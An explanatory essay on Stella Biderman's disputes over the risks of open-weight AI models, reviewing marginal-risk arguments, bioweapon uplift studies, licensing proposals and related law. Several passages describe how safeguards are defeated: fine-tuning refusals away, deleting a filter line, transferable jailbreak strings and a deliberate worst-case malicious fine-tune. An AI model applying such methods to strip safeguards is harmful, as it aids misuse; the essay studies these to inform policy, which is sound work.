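# Stella Biderman's disputes with the safety arguments against open-weight AI models

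## Who is Stella Biderman, and what case against open-weight models does she dispute?

Stella Biderman is an AI researcher and the executive director of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and publishes them for anyone to download. Many people who work on AI safety think developers should stop publishing their models once the models can help someone cause mass harm. Biderman has disputed this position since 2023. She accepts that AI can cause harm, but argues that advocates of restriction have not shown how much publication adds to dangers that exist anyway. She has made this argument most forcefully about biological weapons.

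Independent researchers founded EleutherAI in 2020, after OpenAI built the language model GPT-3 and declined to release it. Biderman recounts in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her statement to a US Senate forum, that the founders thought this stifled research into what such models can do, where they fail and what biases they carry. So they trained similar models and gave them away, and three of these were in turn the largest open source language model in the world. The group began among programmers on the chat platform Discord. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, it became a research institute after two and a half years, with 20 people able to work for it full-time.

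EleutherAI's best-known research tool is probably Pythia, a family of models that all learned from the same data in the same order. EleutherAI published the finished models along with more than 140 snapshots saved during training, a number that Mozilla's short biography *Stella Biderman* highlights. The snapshots let researchers with little computing power study how a model changes as it learns. Researchers who can only send questions to a company's chatbot cannot do that. Biderman also told the Senate forum that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their models' limits.

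Biderman has closer ties to the AI safety community than her disputes with it suggest. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability, or what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, at EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Staff* page now lists "open-weight safety" among the subjects Belrose's team studies. Biderman also comments as StellaAthena on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work. She has helped people there use Pythia in their experiments, but has also told them that a study offered as evidence of a bioweapon risk was not evidence of one, and that requiring a licence to adapt Meta's Llama 2 model would be "absurd and harmful".

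She also doesn't defend the AI industry. In August 2026 she said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that if the goal were to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should be developing frontier models at all. *Lessons from Stella Biderman* reproduces the remark. Her position goes further than most proposals to restrict publication, but it is a different complaint because it applies to every company at the frontier, whether or not the company publishes anything.

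### What it means to publish a model

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. The weights are what the developer has paid for. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, given a fairly short program and a powerful enough computer.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer may also publish the training data and code. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with weights, data and code, and gives Pythia as an example. In the 2023 debate, people often used "open source" for models released with only their weights as well. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can see their requests, refuse some of them, ban a user or withdraw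 the model.

Much of the dispute is about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records to make it more useful to doctors. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, or teach it something its developer left out. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models and can inspect the data those customers send, but nobody inspects what people do with open weights on their own machines.

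A developer who regrets releasing a model can take the file down but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and those people can pass them on. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. Releasing a corrected version doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who wants the dangerous version has no reason to replace it.

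### The case for restriction

An early and careful statement of the case came from Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. ("Foundation model" is a broader term for large, general-purpose AI models, including language models.) Many of the authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and their acknowledgements thank Biderman for feedback. Reduced to its skeleton, the argument runs:

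1. Some coming models will materially help people cause mass harm.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Release is irreversible.
4. So developers should withhold the weights of models above some level of capability.

In the paper, mass harm includes new biological or chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. One measure it mentions is tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its evidence that models were moving toward enabling such harm was thin, which was unavoidable in 2023. The paper cites a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had biosecurity experts test its system at length. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology compared with internet access alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but thought it could become real within two to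 three years.

The evidence about safeguards was much firmer. A user could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning takes more skill, roughly what a graduate course in machine learning provides, and teaching a model a new dangerous ability also takes a suitable dataset. Publishing a model's weights can also help people bypass the safeguards on other companies' models. Researchers used the weights of two open-weight models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

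Seger and colleagues also doubted that openness would make AI models safer the way it does ordinary software. Publishing software's code tends to make it safer because more people find and fix its flaws. But flaws in an AI model are slow to find and often have no simple fix, and nobody can make the people who have already built on the model install a fix.

Their conclusion is milder than the bare argument suggests. They would have developers withhold some models "at least initially", until society has better defences, and meanwhile offer access in stages or give vetted researchers more access than the public. In a footnote, they add that they do not claim existing models are already too risky and that they make no prediction about the next generation. In the main text, however, they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough for extreme harm. These passages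 are in tension, but the fairest reading is that the paper recommends a precaution rather than making a forecast.

The authors also suggest that, because safeguards come off so easily, it is often better if the model never has the worrying ability. They point to Stability AI, which removed inappropriate images from the training data of later versions of Stable Diffusion. In 2025 Biderman and her co-authors tried the same idea on dangerous biology in a study called "Deep Ignorance".

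The models that Seger and colleagues had in mind now exist. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as able to stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models.

### Which premise is in dispute

Two of the three premises appear in a paper Biderman co-wrote with 24 others. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) states that releasing weights is irreversible and that users can fine-tune safeguards away. The premise still open to dispute is that the models will materially help people cause mass harm. The step from the premises to the conclusion is also open to dispute, because withholding weights only makes sense if the alternative is safer and the benefits lost are smaller than the harm avoided.

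Biderman told the senators that the filters on commercial models are "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe", and that people subvert them easily. If she is right, the safety gap between open-weight and closed models is narrower than it looks. But even a flawed filter has some value, and a company that discovers an abuse can block the user and fix the filter, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither. How much safer this makes closed models has to be measured case by case.

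### Marginal risk

The measure that Kapoor and colleagues propose for this is marginal risk: the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other tools, such as search engines, books and closed models. The idea was not new with them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces it to an earlier policy brief by some of the same authors. They define it in words. A simple formula, which is not theirs, captures most of it:

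marginal risk = (probability of the harm with the release − probability without it) × severity of the harm

The formula assumes that the harm would be equally bad with or without the release. If the release would also make an attack deadlier, one has to multiply each probability by the severity of the attack in that case before subtracting. The result can be negative if a published model helps the people who prevent attacks more than it helps the attackers.

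How much risk a model adds depends on what "without it" means. A capable new open-weight model may add a good deal of risk compared with a world that has only search engines, but next to nothing compared with one where people can already download Kimi K3. Both answers are correct. Even if each release in a long series adds almost nothing, together they could add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines and want analysts to say which one they are using.

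Their framework, which belongs to all 25 authors and not to Biderman in particular, breaks the assessment into six steps. They adapted it from computer security and worked through it for sexual images of real people, made or altered without consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups who target acquaintances and public figures.
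2. Establish the risk that exists without open-weight models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a particular person, the results take less skill than Photoshop, and there are several documented cases of real harm.
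5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. The models run on a laptop or a phone, so stopping their spread is hopeless, though platforms can act against the images and against versions built for the purpose.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already out.

The authors concluded that open-weight models add considerable risk in this case and that good defences are hard to find, so their framework does not always clear such models. For a second case, the automated search for software flaws, they judged the added risk low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They made that judgement in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In August 2026, Biderman still held that wide access to AI would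 not favour attackers in the long run.

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. One of the six, by Seger and colleagues, lacked three of the six steps in its treatment of cyberattacks, including evidence of marginal risk. Another, on biological weapons, lacked four. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study may still be right, but is not enough on its own to show that open-weight models make society less safe.

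Seger and colleagues can answer that they never claimed to have shown it. They were writing about models that did not exist yet, and if a release cannot be undone, a developer who waits for proof of harm has waited too long. The two sides mainly disagree about who should carry the burden of proof while the evidence is poor, and no list of steps can settle that. The framework has other gaps, most of which its authors admit. It offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its authors also set aside scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over, which they call speculative and which many safety researchers worry about most.

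Two people can accept the same formula and still fail to address each other's arguments. Suppose the chance that someone will start a pandemic that kills ten million people is 2 in 100,000 without a certain release and 3 in 100,000 with it. The increase is only 1 in 100,000, but multiplied by ten million deaths, it comes to 100 expected deaths. Someone who worries about catastrophe will say that 100 deaths is a lot of harm for a software release, and that it is reckless to dismiss a risk because its probability is small.

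A sceptic will ask where the one in 100,000 came from, because the result depends on it. If the true difference is one in ten million, the model adds one expected death, and if it is one in 1,000, the model adds 10,000. If an attacker learns nothing from the model that a library wouldn't provide, it adds none, however deadly the pandemic. The difference is far too small to observe directly, but researchers can observe whether people who have a model get further with the steps of such an attack than people who don't.

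## Is there evidence that open models make biological attacks easier?

Early attempts to observe this were small. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Most of them worked at MIT or at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics. They recruited 17 people, from novices to graduate students in biology, and asked them to play bioterrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants had one to three hours to question two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, and could also search the web.

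One version of Llama 2 was Meta's own, with its safeguards in place. A developer outside Meta had fine-tuned the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to answer anything. The researchers told the participants to state their murderous intentions openly, which made their requests easy for even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards to catch. The Meta version was meant to stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards, and Spicy for the same model after someone has downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards.

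Meta's version nearly always refused to help, while Spicy nearly always tried. The researchers then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need. No participant obtained all of it, though one came close, and several learned that the project was feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Gopal and colleagues wrote that publishing existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but they were sure that publishing future models would, however good their safeguards.

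The study had no control group of participants attempting the same task without the model. Comparing the two versions showed that a model without safeguards answers more questions, but not what 17 people with a search engine would have found in three hours. Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They claimed that a model makes the information quicker and easier to use, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy, but not that the information was unavailable elsewhere. That is plausible, but measuring how much quicker and easier a model makes it would require a control group.

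### What counts as evidence

On 2 November 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published a post on LessWrong called "Propaganda or Science". It argued that the research behind warnings about open-weight models and bioterrorism, including studies that Seger and colleagues had cited, was too weak to support the policies people were drawing from it. A commenter, Chris Leong, agreed that a control group is vital for good science. He still thought the Llama 2 study was enough to justify temporary regulation while researchers prepared better ones. Biderman answered that it "doesn't provide evidence that LLMs increase bioweapon risk". (An LLM is a large language model.)

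Leong asked what Biderman meant by evidence. Another commenter said that an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, but that many people reserve the word for reasonably strong evidence. Leong replied that he was using the broad sense and that Biderman seemed to be using a stricter one.

The definition can be written as a ratio:

strength of the evidence = probability of the result if the model helps ÷ probability of the result if it adds nothing

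Even if Llama 2 added nothing to a web search, the participants would still have collected a good part of the checklist, because, as Gopal and colleagues acknowledge, the information is available online and in scientific publications. A chatbot that only repeated what is on the web would have put the same information in the chat logs. The result would have looked much the same whether or not Llama 2 added anything, so it is little evidence either way.

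The likelihood ratio is probably not exactly one. If all 17 participants had made no progress, that would have been a reason to think the model useless, so their partial success must be slight evidence that it helps. Leong was therefore right that the study is evidence in the broad sense. But if the ratio were 1.2, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that Llama 2 helped attackers should raise that estimate to only about 23%. Hardly anyone would change a law over that, so Biderman was right in the sense that is useful for policy.

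Leong's case for regulation didn't depend much on the study. Later in the thread he wrote that better evaluations would very probably confirm the danger of open models. Someone who expects that can reasonably want to act early, but the expectation has to be based on something other than the study.

One of the study's authors also replied, conceding that a comparison with Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The author said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The author agreed that without it, the study did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the paper's concern, which was about future models.

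The author also thought critics had misunderstood why a model is useful. It can act as a cheap tutor, answering questions that a beginner in a laboratory would otherwise take to a senior colleague. The author asked whether people who expected no effect on bioterrorism would also bet on no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years. This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks models will never help, but a weaker argument about open weights in particular. As someone pointed out in reply, a closed model will also answer innocent-sounding laboratory questions, so if those are the questions that help an attacker, keeping the weights private leaves most of that help available.

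Some of the disagreement could not be settled in public. A SecureBio employee said that people in the field withhold some of their evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. Another commenter replied that people who want laws based on secret information must make sure their public reasoning is beyond reproach.

### The RAND study

A study with a control group followed within three months. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, play attackers and write plans. The 12 main teams, each with three members, were split across four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, called A and B in the report. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours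 on the plan.

Four experts in biology and four in security then judged whether the plans would work, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The square root gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. A plan that scores 9 for one part and 1 for the other gets 3 instead of 5. This makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

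Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Twelve teams is a small sample, however. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly one point in either direction, so the study could have missed a half-point improvement from the models. Differences between the teams also seem to have mattered more than the models did. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with other backgrounds, and the one experienced with language models wrote the highest-scoring plan of all. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding main teams. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to the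 team's diligent reading of scientific papers, but fewer experts judged its plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that had lowered the other scores.

Biderman posted the study on LessWrong on 25 January 2024, under a title stating that RAND did not believe current models were helpful for developing bioweapons. A moderator changed the title to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* (2024), since it made little sense to attribute so specific a belief to such a large organisation. Another commenter pointed out that the experiment covered only the planning of an attack, which is one part of developing a weapon. Biderman's wording had claimed more than the study found. She had criticised the other side for doing the same, on a larger scale, with the Llama 2 study.

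One commenter raised the more serious objection that both models still had their safeguards, so the results applied more to closed models than to open-weight ones. This objection fits model A, which refused so many questions that its teams went back to Google, but it fits model B less well. Two of the four teams using B found it forthcoming or easily got past its safeguards, yet B's teams scored lower on average than the teams with no model. They complained more about slow answers and having to check everything. Removing the safeguards would have saved them time but would not have made the answers correct.

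Biderman doubted the evidence but still supported some regulation. When a commenter hoped that RAND could run the same test on future models before their release, she wanted the US government to force companies to cooperate. She called early access for evaluators, access to base models and access to training data "no-brainers". A base model has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant and refuse requests, so testing one shows more of what the model knows. Another commenter suggested removing the relevant knowledge from the training data, which is the idea behind "Deep Ignorance".

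### What researchers have measured since

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a model improves someone's performance on a harmful task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to measure it in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial came closer than RAND's to the conditions of using a model without safeguards.

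Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three of the procedure's core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models helped more with the earlier stages. People who had them got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and finished one of the basic tasks about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.6 times.

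So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect when novices use models from mid-2025, but a moderate effect is still quite possible.

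The effect was much larger on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, two of which involve a long task using software instead of answering questions. Some participants had up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting as much out of them as they could have.

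This study was smaller, with 57 participants, and some of them found answers to the public tests online, but an effect that large is hard to explain away. The two results are compatible, because a model can tell a novice what to do and help find out why it went wrong, but the novice still needs manual skills that people learn by practice. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for hands-on skill as a barrier, and that a model can put into words much of what an attacker would need to learn. RAND published their paper too, which gives some support to the moderator's objection to attributing a single belief to RAND.

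Both trials studied novices, but most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about people who already have training. A counterargument is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions of people, there would be about 300 of them among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Those with doctorates would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed to pose an equal risk. They might be, given how few novices finished even the simplified laboratory tasks, but nobody has a good estimate of how much likelier they are to succeed or of what share of people want to kill on that scale.

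### Tests of open-weight models

Neither trial compared open-weight models with closed ones. The closest to such a comparison is a study OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with considerable expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, then fine-tuned the model to make it as capable in biology as they could.

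The modified gpt-oss model hardly refused anything. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On a set of tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either, even after fine-tuning.

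Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss would add a little to what open-weight models already available could do, which addressed the marginal-risk question that Biderman and her co-authors had urged developers to ask. On most tests, at least one existing model performed at or near the level of gpt-oss before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version generally did somewhat better than the existing models. But the researchers did not fine-tune those models, so they probably overstated even this small difference.

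These scores come from tests of models alone, with no human participants. They reassured OpenAI partly because, when it ran the tests, it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months. If that is roughly right, the best open-weight models today are more capable in general than anything the participants in the two trials used for most of their work. We can't tell from those trials whether they are also better at helping a novice in a laboratory.

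AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, could change the risk again. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black reported that such agents make it easier for non-experts to undo data filtering in open-weight models built for biology. However, they judged that the model they examined most likely poses a low risk at present.

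### Which of Biderman's claims have lasted

Her demand for a control group has held up best. In the study by Hong and colleagues, about one in 20 novices who were given models completed the core of the procedure within eight weeks. That would have looked alarming without a control group, but about as many novices completed it without a model.

The claim Biderman passed on from RAND, that language models don't help people plan an attack, applied to two models from the summer of 2023 and is not a sound basis for conclusions about the models of 2026. Zhang and colleagues used a control group and found a large effect on the kind of knowledge that planning requires, although their participants answered test questions and did not write attack plans. Developers have also become less confident that their models don't help. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on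 the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, and in February 2026 Anthropic was unsure how the uplift it measured in tests would carry over to the real world.

Her 2023 statement to Leong is still true of the Llama 2 study, but not of the field as a whole. There is now evidence, in her stricter sense, that language models improve novices' performance on biology problems relevant to weapons, and weaker evidence that they help in the laboratory. None of these studies makes the comparison her argument requires, among people using an open-weight model without safeguards, people using a closed model with safeguards, and people using only the internet.

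## Why does Biderman oppose licensing open models, and how do its advocates answer?

Some advocates of restriction wanted to act before better evidence was available. In August 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from the US government. Its executive director, Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, described the aim as building a "stop button for AI" in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023). The federal authority he proposed would also monitor AI hardware. Developers would be strictly liable for severe harm their systems cause, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been careless.

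The licence would apply to "frontier AI", meaning any model that crossed at least one of several thresholds. These included size, training cost, a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, and a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Llama 2 scored 68.9%, and Larsen explained on LessWrong that the Center had deliberately set the MMLU threshold just above that. He reasoned that anyone who wanted a weaker model could already use Llama 2, while someone might plausibly build a stronger one into something dangerous. He thought probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but he wanted the government to have the power to say no well before one could.

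The margin was very thin. Critics pointed out that people had already fine-tuned dozens of versions of Llama 2 to score above 70%, and that Llama 2 itself had crossed the data threshold. A defender of the proposal then asked what was so crazy about requiring a licence to fine-tune Llama 2, and Biderman replied with most of her objections.

### Enforcement and fines

Biderman's first objection was that licensing would be impossible to enforce, and that a government damages its credibility when it passes laws and then doesn't enforce them. She was right about fine-tuning, because people had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times, and anyone with a copy could fine-tune it without telling anybody. Another critic thought enforcement would require universal surveillance by a superintelligence.

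Training a frontier model from scratch is easier to police than fine-tuning, because it takes a large number of specialised chips, which the Center wanted to monitor. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that licensing would fail even here, since malicious actors would not apply for a licence. They would still need the chips, though. And a law that can't be enforced against a hobbyist at home can still stop a company from publishing a new model, which is the step Seger and colleagues wanted developers to hold back from. Biderman's objection therefore defeats the case for licensing fine-tuning, but not the case for licensing the original release.

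She also predicted that large companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business. She argued that OpenAI would not bother with a licence, while small developers would stop work and wait for the government's permission. One commenter put OpenAI's 2022 spending on computing power at more than $400 million. A $1 million fine would have been less than 0.25% of that, but would have ended most independent projects.

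Biderman made an exception for fines harsh enough to wipe out the profit from a model. Legislators can write such fines, or let a court halt a training run, so her argument applies mainly to weak penalties. It is stronger against strict liability, because a large company can insure itself or pay a claim, whereas a nonprofit that gives its models away has no income from them to cover one and might stop publishing.

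Biderman also endorsed objections by two other commenters, 1a3orn and gallabytes. The latter feared that regulators would approve only outdated safety methods, as happens with medical treatments. A supporter of the proposal could not think of a safety method that regulators would plausibly ban. Someone then suggested that regulation could do harm less directly, because if language models turn out to be among the safest kinds of AI agent, restricting them could leave the world with more dangerous kinds and fewer useful assistants. The supporter conceded that regulation could do harm in this way but doubted the example, because the proposal would restrict the other kinds of agent too.

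### Who would need a licence

The Center had said that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Biderman asked who its expert advisers were and whether those developers had checked this claim. Larsen replied that he had not yet asked the advisers for permission to name them, and that the Center was talking with small companies and others. He said that if feedback showed the claim was false, the Center would rethink its proposals or remove the claim from its advocacy.

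Biderman replied that he had already received this feedback in the same thread. She gave him credit for admitting that he might drop the claim, but was sad that he didn't seem to care about limiting the law to potentially dangerous models. EleutherAI's existing work was at little risk, since its Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, well under the data threshold. She was concerned about the nonprofit and independent developers building on newer models. One critic searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for Llama 2 and found 3,276 models.

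Larsen made substantial concessions. He dropped the data threshold, promised to exempt existing open models, and offered a fast track for models that were clearly not dangerous. He also planned a lower tier whose developers would have to report their models but would not need a licence. Finally, he reworded the disputed claim to describe the law as covering a few large labs "and people working with their models". He defended the new wording by saying that most AI development involves small systems, such as image classifiers and weather forecasts. Biderman thought this dodged the issue, because it amounted to saying that most people don't work on language models. A later version of the Center for AI Policy's announcement also replaced the "stop button" with capacity "to safeguard AI development".

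Biderman was right about who would be affected, and a better threshold would not have solved the problem for long. Another commenter explained why. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ computing operations, using the methods of 2023, and that better methods double what developers get from each operation every year:

effective computing = actual computing × 2^(years since 2023)

After ten years the multiplier is about 1,000, so a developer needs only 10²⁴ operations to build the same dangerous model. To keep covering that model, the threshold has to fall a thousandfold over that time, and it will cover a growing number of ordinary developers. The commenter expected the proposal to affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years and considered this basically unavoidable.

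This is awkward for Larsen, who was promising to leave most developers alone, but also for Biderman. If small developers will eventually be able to build something catastrophic, the burden a law would place on them is not enough reason to exempt them. The argument then depends on whether coming models will materially help people cause mass harm, which Biderman disputes. One participant suspected that this was the real disagreement in the thread, since most of the critics didn't seem to believe in catastrophic risk from AI. Another replied that the critics' motives have no bearing on whether a policy is flawed.

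### Whether the law would be constitutional

Biderman also doubted that such a law would be legal in the US. She argued that it would regulate all activity, even work on models that nobody releases, and asked for a precedent. A commenter cited drug and weapons regulation as precedents, and added that the commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between the states, "lets basically everything through".

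The commenter had the stronger argument. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the Commerce Clause lets Congress forbid people to grow cannabis at home for their own medical use, even if they sell none of it. By the same reasoning, the clause probably covers a model that never leaves the laboratory.

Biderman made the stronger reply that the clause "doesn't let the government institute prior restraint on speech". A prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and US courts rarely allow one. Drugs and weapons are not speech, so those precedents don't answer this objection. Encryption software is a closer comparison. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before publishing his encryption code. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear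 the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became settled law.

A court might be slower to treat model weights as speech than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. Training a model in private is even less like speech. The free-speech objection is therefore serious against a licence to publish but weaker against a licence to train. The enforcement objection is stronger against a licence to train, because private training, at least on a small scale, is not as easy to police as publication by a company.

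### What EleutherAI asked of lawmakers

Biderman's organisation, EleutherAI, has not opposed regulation as such. In July 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, GitHub and others wrote in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* that AI needs standards, oversight and clear liability for harm. They wanted the Act to exempt people who collaboratively develop and publish open source components, and to set proportionate requirements for foundation models. Posting on LessWrong as StellaAthena, Biderman said that EleutherAI had co-written the letter and complained that a news report had grouped the organisation with "other companies".

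EleutherAI used its own work to explain the problem with the European Parliament's draft, which made no distinction between Google, a nonprofit and a hobbyist. The draft would have treated each of more than 5,000 versions and training snapshots of Pythia as a separate model, with its own documentation, testing and reporting. It also required energy figures for the computers used in training, but EleutherAI rents its computers, and the owners regard some of those figures as trade secrets. EleutherAI promised to comply with the final law as well as it could and to publish what compliance cost.

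An expert quoted by Tech Monitor objected that open source and safe deployment don't go together, because there is no easy way to take responsibility for misuse. That is a fair point about misuse, but it doesn't justify 5,000 separate reports on a research project. The EU seems to have accepted both points. The final AI Act contains exemptions for open source, but they mostly don't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk (Osborne, 2025, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*).

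EleutherAI made a broader argument in 2024, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI called restrictions a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit. It pointed to hospitals and public offices that can't send private data to an outside company, and to researchers who need to examine a model's training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, took the opposite side in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). It agreed that current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk, but argued that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training or rule out hidden ones afterwards. On that view, a developer who publishes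 weights takes an irreversible step without knowing what the model can do.

California came closer to passing a law. Its bill SB 1047, as it stood in early August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to give "reasonable assurance" that these would not enable critical harm. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) welcomed its plan for public computing power but called that standard too vague. They also compared open models to a word processor, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note on it. The comparison is weak because a word processor doesn't help anyone plan a kidnapping, and the dispute is about whether AI models give that sort of help. Their complaint about vagueness was better, since a developer has no obvious way to prove what strangers will do with later versions of its model. Later in August,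 legislators replaced the standard with "reasonable care" and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to readers from the education company DeepLearning.AI, celebrated the veto.

### A hundred thousand deaths a year

These objections would matter little if open-weight models were going to cause a great many deaths. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the number in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which he wrote in 2025, soon after Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt thought that releasing open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had it.

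Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt put the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million, and thought the models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by "somewhat more than 0.1%":

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 requires either a rise of about 0.33 percentage points in the chance or an average pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt expects the worst outcomes to be far worse than the typical one, so his figures can be reconciled, but they are rough. He says the estimate is quite uncertain and depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One reader thought 0.1% was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists have long had cheap ways to do enormous damage and haven't used them.

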